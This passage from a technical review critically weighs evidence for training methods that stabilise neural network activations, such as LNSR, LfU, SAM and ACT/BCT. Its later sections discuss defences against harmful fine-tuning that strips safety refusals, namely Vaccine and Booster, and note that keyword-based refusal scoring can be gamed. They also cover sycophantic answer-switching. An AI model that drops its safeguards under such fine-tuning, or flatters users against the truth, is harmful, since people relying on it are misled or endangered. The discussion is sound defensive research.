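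The paper gives the best run for each new set but no standard deviations. BioASQ is the only set where the average LNSR run beats the best of the five ordinary runs (66.27). On TextbookQA, where the gains look large, the best ordinary run scored 55.33 and the best run with standard LNSR scored 55.10. The six gains aren't independent evidence, because the same five models were tested on all six sets. The SQuAD gains are also less certain than the paper's p-values of around $10^{-8}$ suggest. A t-test on the reported means and spreads for RoBERTa's F1 gives p-values of about 0.06 for standard LNSR and 0.003 for neighbour noise.

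SMART did as well as standard LNSR on average without penalising hidden layers, so this experiment gives no evidence that the layer-wise penalty matters for new domains. L²-SP, which pulls the weights towards their pretrained values during fine-tuning, reached 94.53 on SQuAD, matching the better LNSR variant. Hua and colleagues don't report L²-SP's scores on the new domains, so it is unclear whether LNSR helps there because activations become stable or because the model stays closer to its pretrained state.

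### Whether hidden layers add to output consistency

Dropout allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of penalty. Like the Π-model, R-Drop (2021) penalises disagreement between the predictions from two passes with different dropout, and it trains both passes on the correct label. LR-Drop, introduced in *Layer-wise Regularized Dropout for Neural Language Models* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2024), also penalises the squared distance between the two passes' activations at each layer and the squared distance between their attention weights. The scores below are averages over five runs on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding datasets that includes the four above.

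| Model | Ordinary | R-Drop (outputs only) | LR-Drop (outputs and layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.85 | 84.06 | 84.55 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.93 | 89.73 | 90.41 |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.46 | 90.03 | 90.68 |

Output consistency accounts for about half to seven-tenths of the total gain, and the layer terms add 0.5 to 0.7 points. R-Drop also trains on two passes per example, so the second pass can't explain the difference, but tuning might. Ni and colleagues chose three penalty weights per task from four possible values each, which gives 64 combinations, whereas R-Drop has only one weight. They report a p-value of 0.0034 for the average difference from R-Drop but no standard deviations for individual tasks. LR-Drop adds the activation and attention terms together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

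JacHess replaces the perturbed pass with derivatives. Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, penalise the size of each layer's Jacobian, which governs its response to small noise, and also of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For layer $k$ and a random sample $D^{(k)}$ of its coordinates, the penalty is

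$$\sum_k \Big( \lambda^{(k)} \lVert J^{(k)}\rVert_F + \lambda^{(k)} \sum_{d \in D^{(k)}} \lVert H_d^{(k)}\rVert_F \Big)$$

Because words are discrete, all derivatives are taken with respect to their embeddings. Random projections estimate the norms without computing the full matrices.

JacHess gives smoother layers a larger penalty weight. Jukić and Šnajder measure the Jacobian norms $j$ of the pretrained model's layers and set the weights to a constant times $\text{softmax}(-j)$. Three layers with norms of 1, 2 and 3 would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the total weight. With norms of 10 and 20, the smoother layer would get about 22,000 times the weight of the other. In LNSR, by contrast, the layers that move most dominate the sum of squared distances. Jukić and Šnajder want to preserve the pretrained model's pattern of smoothness across layers, so JacHess, like L²-SP, is partly a way to retain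 what the model learned in pretraining.

They fine-tuned BERT, LLaMA-2 7B and three OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They report higher accuracy on GLUE than with ordinary fine-tuning, and better calibration, meaning the models' predicted probabilities more closely match how often they are right. They also tested how well the models withstood disturbed embeddings and corrupted words. GLUE is an in-distribution test here, so the accuracy gains support the narrower version of the causal claim.

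Applying the penalty to separate, unlabelled text gave larger gains. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes the same two variants. The unlabelled phase minimises only the penalty, so only the fine-tuning on labelled examples guards against collapse. Ordinary fine-tuning does not use the unlabelled text, so a fair comparison needs a baseline that also uses it.

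### Enzymes unlike those in training

The other out-of-distribution test comes from biochemistry. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudodata-guided Invariant Representation Learning Boosts the Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, predict two properties of a pair made up of an enzyme and the molecule it acts on: $k_{cat}$, the number of reactions an enzyme molecule can catalyse per second, and $K_m$, the concentration of the other molecule at which the enzyme works at half its top speed. They alter each pair by hiding 10% of the enzyme's amino acids and either masking parts of the molecule or writing its chemical formula in an equivalent way. The penalty is the squared distance between the joint representations of the original and altered pairs, so it acts on one hidden representation rather than every layer.

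The penalty was added to four existing prediction models, which were tested on enzymes grouped by how similar their sequences were to those in training. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that a model explains, with and without the penalty. The 40% split contains the enzymes least similar to those in training.

| Base model | $k_{cat}$, 99% split | $k_{cat}$, 40% split | $K_m$, 99% split | $K_m$, 40% split |
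|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLKCat | 0.117 → 0.210 | 0.102 → 0.132 | 0.383 → 0.402 | 0.353 → 0.392 |
| UniKP | 0.372 → 0.408 | 0.260 → 0.312 | 0.493 → 0.516 | 0.449 → 0.462 |
| CatPred | 0.404 → 0.406 | 0.365 → 0.368 | 0.533 → 0.537 | 0.475 → 0.478 |
| OmniESI | 0.409 → 0.475 | 0.342 → 0.410 | 0.541 → 0.576 | 0.472 → 0.519 |

$R^2$ rose in every cell, and in all sixteen results for the 60% and 80% splits. This consistency is the study's best evidence, because the study reports no seeds or spread. CatPred's gains are mostly tiny, though, and the method seems to improve prediction generally rather than make it more robust to unfamiliar enzymes. Averaged over the four models, the gain for $k_{cat}$ was 0.049 on the 99% split and 0.038 on the 40% split, and for $K_m$ it was 0.020 and 0.026.

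It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Wu and colleagues varied its weight from 0.005 to 50 when predicting $K_m$. On the 40% split, $R^2$ was 0.501 at the lowest weight, 0.519 at their chosen weight of 0.5, and 0.504 at the highest. The chosen setting matches the OmniESI result in the table, whose baseline is 0.472. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the model still achieved about three-fifths of the gain, which suggests that something else in the new training set-up helped, or that results vary a good deal between runs. A run with the same set-up and a weight of zero would help to settle this. Wu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the masking rate using results from the out-of-distribution splits, which would inflate the scores somewhat.

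In a further test, OmniESI with the penalty predicted whether each of 17 engineered enzyme variants was more or less efficient than the natural enzyme, and got 13 right. Without a score for OmniESI alone, it is unclear whether the penalty helped.

### Perturbing without a distance penalty

Hua and colleagues also did control runs in which they added noise to BERT-large's activations but omitted the penalty. The table shows gains over ordinary fine-tuning, again with 25 seeds.

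| Training | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | +0.49 | +0.38 | −0.36 | −0.04 |
| Gaussian noise and penalty | +3.18 | +0.93 | +2.81 | +0.85 |
| Neighbour noise only | +3.01 | −0.16 | +1.08 | +0.69 |
| Neighbour noise and penalty | +4.20 | +0.35 | +2.90 | +0.94 |

With plain Gaussian noise, nearly all of the gain depends on the penalty. With neighbour noise, perturbation alone gives about 70% of the gain on RTE and STS-B, and over a third on CoLA, probably because a step towards a real neighbour resembles a new training example more often than a random step does. A fourth epoch of ordinary fine-tuning added at most 0.6 points, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

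The noise-only runs are an imperfect control because their models learn to predict the label from noisy activations, while LNSR uses clean ones. Training on the label in both passes, with no distance term, would better isolate the penalty's effect.

HyPe, a 2023 fine-tuning method from Yuan and colleagues, also adds noise to the hidden layers without a distance penalty, and it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on GLUE. The most recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For speed, developers often use one piece of software to generate the answers and another to compute the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Each update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, and extreme ratios can destabilise training.

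Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, add Gaussian noise to the input of every layer when they compute the probabilities for the update, and let training adjust the amount of noise. The ratio for an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

$$\frac{\pi_{\theta,\sigma}(a \mid x, \delta)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}$$

where $\delta$ is the noise, $\sigma$ its size, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the undisturbed model that wrote the answer. A baseline called Bypass uses the same ratio without noise, so comparing the two isolates the perturbation. The scores are averages over five sets of maths problems.

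| Model | Bypass | With noise | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.82 | 36.83 | 36.41 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.12 | 67.52 | 66.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with a Python interpreter | 46.66 | 50.53 | 48.74 |

Perturbation alone added 2 to 4 points over the matched baseline. A version that computes the ratio token by token scored higher still on the smallest model, at 37.87. Each score averages 32 sampled answers per problem, which reduces sampling error but doesn't measure variation between training runs. Adding noise to the hidden layers also worked better than adding it only to the final scores for each token.

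These gains may have little to do with generalisation in the usual sense. In the single-turn experiments, two of the baselines suffered sudden jumps in their gradients late in training and lost much of their reward, while the perturbed runs stayed steady. The theorem in the paper also concerns the mismatch between the two pieces of software. If $\zeta$ is the mismatch, expressed as noise on the $d$-dimensional input, the divergence between the perturbed model and the one that writes the answers is at most

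$$-\ln\alpha + \frac{C\,d\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\zeta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ falls below 1 as the noise distorts the model's probabilities. Doubling the noise cuts the second term to a quarter but can raise the first. Neither term involves new data.

Ye and colleagues still compare the outputs of a disturbed model with those of an undisturbed one, through the ratio, and their objective stops rewarding changes that push the ratio outside a set range. But no term penalises the distance between the two models' hidden activations. Noise of a fixed size may even have the opposite effect on activations from LNSR. A distance penalty falls when activations shrink, whereas a network trained to answer correctly despite added noise can reduce the noise's effect by making its activations larger. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*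 (2026) multiplies each MLP activation by $1 + \xi$, where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, so the disturbance grows with the activation and larger activations no longer reduce its effect.

### Output stability and the speed of learning

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, train small transformers from scratch with a term that acts on outputs and leaves the hidden layers free. They make an altered input $Y$ by keeping each token of the original $X$ with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise drawing a random one. If $M(X)_i$ is the model's probability for answer $i$, the term added to the loss is

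$$-\gamma \sum_i M(X)_i \, M(Y)_i$$

This rewards confidence as well as consistency. With two possible answers, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 on both inputs is perfectly consistent, and its sum is 0.5. A model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 on both inputs is equally consistent, but its sum is 0.82.

The experiments used tasks known for "grokking", where performance on held-out data improves suddenly after a long period without progress. In one task, the model learns to add two numbers modulo 113, and the extra term cut the number of iterations needed from about 4,500 to 3,300. The paper reports this as a 36% increase in speed, which corresponds to 27% fewer iterations. In the other, the model has to find two or three secret bits in a string of 10 to 100 bits and report whether an odd number of them are 1, despite some wrong training labels. The reported increase in speed on this task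 was about 35%.

On text from Wikipedia, a four-layer model with the extra term reached 70% accuracy in predicting the next token after about 1,000 iterations, compared with 4,000 without it. The task was far easier than ordinary language modelling, with a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples of 20 tokens each. The compared runs share one random seed, so it is unknown how much the speed-up varies. Haris and colleagues also tried many settings of $\rho$ and $\gamma$, which gave the regularised model more chances to do well. Both models eventually reached 70%, and the held-out text came from the same source as the training text, so the result is about learning speed, not performance on unfamiliar data.

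The addition result is hard to explain as learning a useful invariance. At the value used in the experiment, $\rho = 0.25$, each number stays in place with probability 0.625, so both stay only 39% of the time. In nearly all other cases the correct answer changes, yet the extra term still rewards giving the same answer. The term may help by making predictions more confident or by interfering with memorisation, but the experiments don't separate these possibilities.

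Haris and colleagues also followed stability during training without the extra term, using the product of a function's values on the two inputs as their measure. For a function $f$ of random inputs with correlation $\rho$, it equals

$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f) = \sum_\alpha \rho^{|\alpha|} \hat f(\alpha)^2$$

Here $f$ is a sum of terms, $\hat f(\alpha)$ is the size of one of them, and $|\alpha|$ is its degree, which for yes-or-no inputs is the number of inputs it combines. Terms that combine many inputs lose most of their contribution under noise. Only the constant term loses nothing, so a function with very high stability by this measure barely depends on its input. For example, at $\rho = 0.5$, a function with 99% of the maximum stability can have at most 2% of its weight outside the constant term.

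Checking whether an odd number of three bits are 1 requires a single term that combines all three, so the correct function has a stability of only $0.5^3$, an eighth of the maximum. An untrained transformer is far more stable than that. As it learned the task, its stability fell towards the correct function's level, starting well before the loss on held-out data dropped. Haris and colleagues therefore call stability a leading indicator of generalisation, though here a decrease signalled progress. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model with the extra term stayed stable and learned faster, while the other became less stable as it learned. Haris and colleagues suggest that among models with similar validation loss, the best may be the one whose stability is closest to that of the function it should learn. For the hidden-bits task, that target can be calculated from the formula, but nobody knows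 it for ordinary language.

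## Training experiments with simulated harmful weight updates

Fine-tuning a model on other data changes its weights and can remove abilities it already had. LfU, Nam and colleagues' method, simulates this damage during training. At every step, it makes a temporary, slightly worse version of the model and penalises the distance between that version's activations and the original model's. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), Vaccine and Booster also simulate damaging changes but penalise other quantities, so comparing them with LfU helps to show whether any benefit comes from stable activations.

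### What the LfU penalty measures

LfU makes the worse version of the model by moving new low-rank adapters a distance $\alpha$ up the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. A variant that needs less compute instead moves steering vectors, which are added to the activations at each layer.

For a small step, the penalty has a simple form. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapters' weights, $u = g/\lVert g\rVert$ its direction, and $J_\ell$ the matrix of derivatives of layer $\ell$'s activations with respect to those weights. Then

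$$\tilde h_\ell - h_\ell \approx \alpha J_\ell u, \qquad \lVert \tilde h_\ell - h_\ell\rVert^2 \approx \alpha^2 \lVert J_\ell u\rVert^2$$

The penalty is therefore $\alpha^2$ times the squared rate at which the activations change along the loss gradient. LNSR's random noise averages over all directions, so it can miss a sensitive one. LfU measures sensitivity only in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

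The earlier network has weights 2 and 3 and input 1, so its activations are 2 and 6. For simplicity, this example perturbs the weights directly. If the correct output is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (3, 2), with length 3.61. A step of length 0.1 changes the weights to 2.083 and 3.055 and the activations to 2.083 and 6.365. The squared distances between the old and new activations are 0.007 and 0.133, compared with 0.007 and 0.130 from the formula. If the correct output were 5.99, the gradient would be a hundred times shorter, but the step and the penalty would be the same because the gradient is divided by its length. The penalty therefore doesn't fade as the model fits its training examples.

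At the last layer, the penalty also limits how much the simulated update can raise the loss. The loss depends on the adapters only through the last layer's activations $h_L$, so the chain rule gives

$$\alpha\lVert g\rVert = \nabla_{h_L} L \cdot \alpha J_L u \le \lVert\nabla_{h_L} L\rVert \; \alpha\lVert J_L u\rVert$$

The left side is approximately the rise in the loss, and $\alpha\lVert J_L u\rVert$ is approximately the distance between the last-layer activations. The distance between activations at an earlier layer does not limit the rise in the loss in this way, because the adapters above that layer also affect the output.

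### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM targets the rise in the loss directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, look for weights $w$ whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

Each SAM step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. In the example, a step of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.93, and SAM minimises this higher loss. SAM doesn't compare activations, so a change in activations that leaves the loss the same adds to LfU's penalty but not to SAM's loss.

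In the original experiments on images, SAM reduced a WideResNet's average error over five runs from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100, even though the runs without SAM could train for twice as many epochs. This is good evidence for training against weight perturbations, but the test images came from the same source as the training images, and the theorem behind the method covers only new data from the training distribution.

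### LfU's results on maths and other tasks

Nam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on four datasets: GSM8k (maths problems), ARC-Challenge (science questions), and Alpagasus Dolly and LIMA (both general instructions with answers). The table gives the average score on three maths tests. The model scored 37.9 before fine-tuning. NEFTune, an earlier method, adds noise to the word embeddings and has no consistency penalty.

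| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | NEFTune | LfU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 51.5 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| Alpagasus Dolly | 37.0 | 39.0 | 43.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| LIMA | 33.8 | 33.8 | 34.8 |

In their abstract, Nam and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.8% on maths, which is the relative gain from 37.0 to 43.2 after training on Alpagasus Dolly. Their introduction attributes this figure to GSM8k, but the relative gain on GSM8k was 5.2%.

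The individual maths tests give a less even picture. These are the scores after training on GSM8k:

| Training | GSM8k | MathQA | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 39.4 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary | 61.6 | 33.9 | 59.1 |
| NEFTune | 62.1 | 33.1 | 65.1 |
| LfU, adapters | 63.1 | 34.2 | 65.2 |
| LfU, steering vectors | 56.3 | 36.0 | 67.3 |

About three-quarters of LfU's gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems, where NEFTune did almost as well as LfU. On the multiple-choice MathQA, ordinary fine-tuning lost 5.5 points and LfU recovered only 0.3 of them. The steering-vector variant had a respectable average of 53.2, but scored 5.3 points below ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8k itself.

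ASDiv also accounts for most of the gain after Alpagasus Dolly training, with its score rising from 41.3 to 54.4. Scores on this test vary widely. For Mistral-7B trained on the same data, they ranged from 9.9 with one rival method to 53.1 with LfU. The scoring program extracts a final number from the answer, so some of this variation probably comes from how the models write their answers rather than how well they calculate.

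The best evidence for LfU is its consistency across the paper's 17 combinations of model and fine-tuning data, including those with the other models. LfU had a higher maths average than ordinary fine-tuning in 16 of them, with a median gain of 1.1 points. It beat NEFTune in 14, tied in two and lost in one, with a median gain of 0.7 points. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share test questions and base models, but chance alone would rarely produce such a pattern. Nam and colleagues give standard deviations for the time per step but none for accuracy, and they mention no repeated training runs.

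The other categories hardly test whether LfU prevents forgetting, because ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8k barely lowered their scores. Helpfulness, the average of TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, rose most, from 44.1 to 45.7. TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 45.1 to 44.2. ToxiGen, a yes-or-no test of whether a text is hateful, rose from 43.1 to 47.1, which is still below the 50 expected from random guessing.

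LfU's 92.1% smaller spread across five rewordings of the GSM8k prompts looks much more impressive, and LfU also had the highest average accuracy. Five wordings give only a rough estimate of spread, but the choice of wordings can't easily explain a thirteenfold difference. The difference could still come from one template that the ordinary model handled badly, and each method was tested on only one trained model.

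Each LfU step takes about three times as long as an ordinary fine-tuning step, but ordinary fine-tuning probably wouldn't match LfU even if it ran for the same amount of time. Between the third and fourth epochs, the GSM8k score rose from 61.6 to 61.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and from 63.1 to 63.9 with LfU.

### Whether the activation penalty causes the gain

Evidence for the causal claim should show the results changing in some orderly way as the penalty gets stronger. The penalty's contribution to the loss is proportional to $\lambda\alpha^2$ under the first-order formula, so the table sorts the maths scores for Llama-3.1-8B after GSM8k training by that product.

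| $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ | $\lambda\alpha^2$ | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 53.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 48.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 48.1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 54.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.4 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 44.5 |

Apart from the two scores of 48.1, the results form a sensible curve that rises to a peak and then falls. Those two scores are more than 3 points below ordinary fine-tuning, although weaker and stronger penalties both did better. Sorting by $\lambda\alpha$, which is closer to the size of the gradient when there is a stop-gradient, doesn't remove the dip. The two scores could be a reporting error, since the runs also match to within 0.2 points in every other category. If they are real, results may vary by several points between runs, which is more than LfU's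 gain of 2.7.

At the other extreme, $\alpha = 0.5$ worsened performance in every category. The knowledge score was 60.4, compared with 73.3 under ordinary fine-tuning, and the reasoning score was 54.1, compared with 65.1. Nam and colleagues suggest that a step this large distorts the model so badly that the perturbed activations carry little meaning, so matching them does harm.

They also compared LfU with other ways to regularise the same training, reporting each alternative's results at the setting they chose from three. One alternative, a size penalty, adds the length of the activation vectors to the loss and uses no perturbation. Another, weight averaging, keeps a running average of the model's weights during training.

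| Training | Maths | Knowledge | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.5 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 44.1 |
| SAM | 53.3 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 44.0 |
| Weight averaging | 53.4 | 71.6 | 61.3 | 44.4 |
| Size penalty | 53.6 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 43.3 |
| Output consistency | 53.9 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 44.9 |
| LfU | 54.2 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 45.7 |

Output consistency uses the same simulated update but compares the two models' predictions instead of their activations. It gained 2.4 points in maths, compared with 2.7 for LfU. Nam and colleagues conclude that consistency in activations matters more than consistency in predictions, but a 0.3-point difference between what appear to be single runs can't support that. They also tried nine settings of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ for LfU and seem to have judged them on the same tests they report, so LfU had more chances to do well.

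The size penalty casts even more doubt on the role of stability, because it gained 2.1 points without comparing any activations. Shrinking the activations is also one way to lower an absolute squared distance, so some of LfU's gain might come from smaller activations rather than stable ones. The paper does not compare activation lengths after each kind of training, which would be needed to check this. It also does not report a run without the stop-gradient, which would help because the stop-gradient may make the penalty act partly as extra training on the task.

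LfU made activations more stable by at least one measure. Nam and colleagues added noise to the word embeddings of GSM8k examples and computed the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy activations at each layer. Across the layers, similarity was higher with LfU than with any other method tested, including NEFTune, which trains with this kind of noise. Stability under simulated weight updates therefore carried over to a different perturbation.

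That doesn't show that the added stability improved the maths scores. The noise test used training examples, and the comparison left out SAM, the size penalty and output consistency. If those three produced most of the gain without making activations more stable, stability would be an unlikely cause. Cosine similarity can also be high simply because all the activations in a layer share a large component, even when their other components differ. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, although the second coordinate has changed sign.

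### Forgetting after further training

Experiments with SAM in pretraining test forgetting more thoroughly. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat later fine-tuning as a perturbation $\Delta$ of the pretrained weights. At the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so the rise in the pretraining loss depends mainly on its second derivatives, collected in the matrix $H$:

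$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta$$

Forgetting is therefore large when fine-tuning moves the weights far, or in directions where the loss curves steeply.

The rise in the loss is roughly linked to the stability of activations. For a well-fitted model, $H$ is approximately $J^\top B J$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the last layer's activations with respect to the weights, and $B$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those activations. The rise in the loss then becomes $\tfrac12 (J\Delta)^\top B (J\Delta)$, which is small if fine-tuning barely changes the last layer's activations on pretraining data. LfU penalises a similar change, but on the fine-tuning data and for a simulated update.

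Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM or with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and fine-tuned them on five datasets. They varied the fine-tuning settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. When 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens learned to write code, pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM's advantage persisted when the models started with the same pretraining loss, so slower learning doesn't fully explain it.

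They then trained OLMo-2-1B, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion more with either SAM or AdamW. After fine-tuning on maths, the SAM version's scores on general benchmarks fell 31% less than the AdamW version's. Rounding the weights to 4 bits also degraded the SAM version 40% less. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also cites work in which SAM reduced forgetting in language models trained on one task after another.

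This is better evidence than LfU's that training against weight perturbations helps, since it covers many model sizes and amounts of data. But SAM trains on the loss, and Watts and colleagues measured the loss and benchmark scores, not activations. They also reduced forgetting by raising the peak learning rate, without simulating any perturbation. In both cases the benefit is keeping old abilities, not performing better on unfamiliar data.

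### Resisting harmful fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. LfU's largest gains are in a test of this problem. Nam and colleagues used 5,000 examples to teach Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it for five steps on harmful answers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

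| Test set | Prompts | Ordinary, before → after | LfU, before → after | Best other method, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 2.7 → 34.8 | 2.4 → 5.8 | 24.2 |
| PureBad | 100 | 3.0 → 55.0 | 4.0 → 10.0 | 37.0 |
| AdvBench | 500 | 0.2 → 7.3 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 4.8 |

The 45-point gap on PureBad is more than seven times its sampling error, even with only 100 prompts. Training on harmful answers makes refusals less likely, and so does LfU's simulated update when the training examples are refusals. The attack therefore closely resembles the perturbation used in training, and theory gives the best reason to expect a benefit when the two are similar.

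The simulated attack lasted only five steps, though, which cover 80 examples at the paper's usual batch size. Nam and colleagues also detected refusals by matching keywords, so an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the dangerous instructions could count as safe. They didn't run SAM or output consistency here, so the test can't show whether regularising the hidden layers made the difference.

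In *Vaccine*, a paper on a dedicated defence, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) first measured how far a model's activations on its safety training examples moved when a customer fine-tuned it. The more harmful data the customer included, the further the activations moved and the more harmful the answers became. They conclude that this drift breaks the model's refusals. But a model without safety training drifted less than the safety-trained one and still gave more harmful answers, so the size of the drift doesn't predict which of two models is safer.

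Vaccine computes the gradient of the safety training loss with respect to the activations at every layer, perturbs each layer's activations in that direction, and trains the model to give the safe answer despite the perturbations. It resembles the method that Wei and Ma built on the all-layer margin. Its loss has no term penalising the distance between activations, but the activations still drifted less than after ordinary safety training.

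To test Vaccine, its developers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, a tenth of which they replaced with harmful answers. They then gave the model new malicious requests and used a separate classifier to measure the share of unsafe answers, called the harmful score. This was 55.2% after ordinary safety training and 48.2% with Vaccine. The direction of the perturbation mattered. A perturbation along the gradient gave a harmful score of 49.0% and 93.6% accuracy on the sentiment task, while random noise of moderate size gave a harmful score of 56.0% and cut accuracy to 73.8%.

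T-Vaccine perturbs only some layers at each step. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that perturbing about the first 20 layers of Llama-2-7B gave a harmful score of 14.6%, while perturbing all 32 gave 23.8%. T-Vaccine picks layers at random, favouring those where the loss on harmful answers has the largest gradient. With eight layers per step, it scored 15.0%. Because it also freezes the layers it doesn't pick, its improvement over Vaccine might come partly from training fewer weights.

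Booster simulates the attack itself. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a term that measures how much one step of harmful training would help an attacker. If $f$ is the loss on safe answers and $h$ the loss on harmful ones, training minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right)$$

For a small step, the term in brackets is approximately $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, so Booster penalises the slope of the harmful loss. This is meant to slow harmful training. The table compares the four methods.

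| Method | Simulated disturbance | What training reduces | Needs harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfU | Step up the fine-tuning loss, in adapters or steering vectors | Distance between activations | No |
| Vaccine | Step up the safety training loss, in every layer's activations | That loss under the disturbance | No |
| T-Vaccine | The same, in selected layers | The same | Yes, to select layers |
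| Booster | Step down the loss on harmful answers, in the weights | The drop in that loss | Yes |

With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, a tenth of them harmful, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 33.7% after ordinary safety training, 28.3% with Vaccine and 8.3% with Booster. (Ordinary safety training did better here than in the first Vaccine experiments, which used different safety data.) With 2,500 examples, the scores were 75.3%, 73.8% and 50.9%. Booster therefore delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. The attack with 1,000 examples lasted about 2,000 steps, compared with five in LfU's test, although LfU's test used a learning rate 30 times as high. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of LfU or compared it directly with Vaccine or Booster.

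Booster also fails abruptly when the simulated step is too large. Its harmful score was 4.7% at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 8.3% at 0.1, but 72.4% at 0.5, compared with 31.8% without the extra term. LfU also broke down at 0.5. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that both Vaccine and Booster need careful tuning and that poor settings can make the defence fail or destabilise training. *Antibody* (2026) notes that some defences may work only with particular settings for the customer's later fine-tuning.

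*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combined the two methods. Perturbing both activations and weights gave the safest content, while perturbing only the weights preserved the most explicit refusals. The experiment used ten prompts and one run per setting, so the pattern may not replicate. If it does, LfU's low attack success rates, which are measured by matching refusal phrases, could overstate how safe its answers are.

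## Training experiments with clean and altered prompts

LfU helped most when the attack resembled the update simulated in training. With prompts, training can resemble real use and attacks more closely, because developers can train on the kind of text that users and attackers add. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) does this by matching the model's activations on clean and altered prompts, while Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) matches its answers. Comparing the two methods helps show whether stable activations have any benefit beyond that of stable answers.

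### Matching answers and matching activations

A clean prompt might be "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4". The altered prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of it. A sycophantic model answers (B) to the clean prompt and (A) to the altered one.

In BCT, which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, the developer runs the original model on the clean prompt and records its answer, (B). Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to give that answer to the altered prompt $p'$. If the recorded answer $y$ has tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on, the loss is

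$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid p', y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. If (B) is a single token with a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11. The activations may change in any way that produces this result.

ACT ignores the answer and instead matches the residual stream on the altered prompt to the original model's on the clean one:

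$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \underset{\ell,\,t}{\text{mean}}\; \big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(p'; \theta) - h_{\ell,t}(p; \theta_0)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $p$ is the clean prompt, $\theta_0$ is the original, frozen weights, and $t$ runs over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The model's answer changes only because these activations change.

Neither method uses the fact that (B) is correct. If the original model had chosen (A) on the clean prompt, both methods would have trained it towards (A). Africa and Mani found that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment.

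### Sycophancy and jailbreaks in Gemma and Gemini

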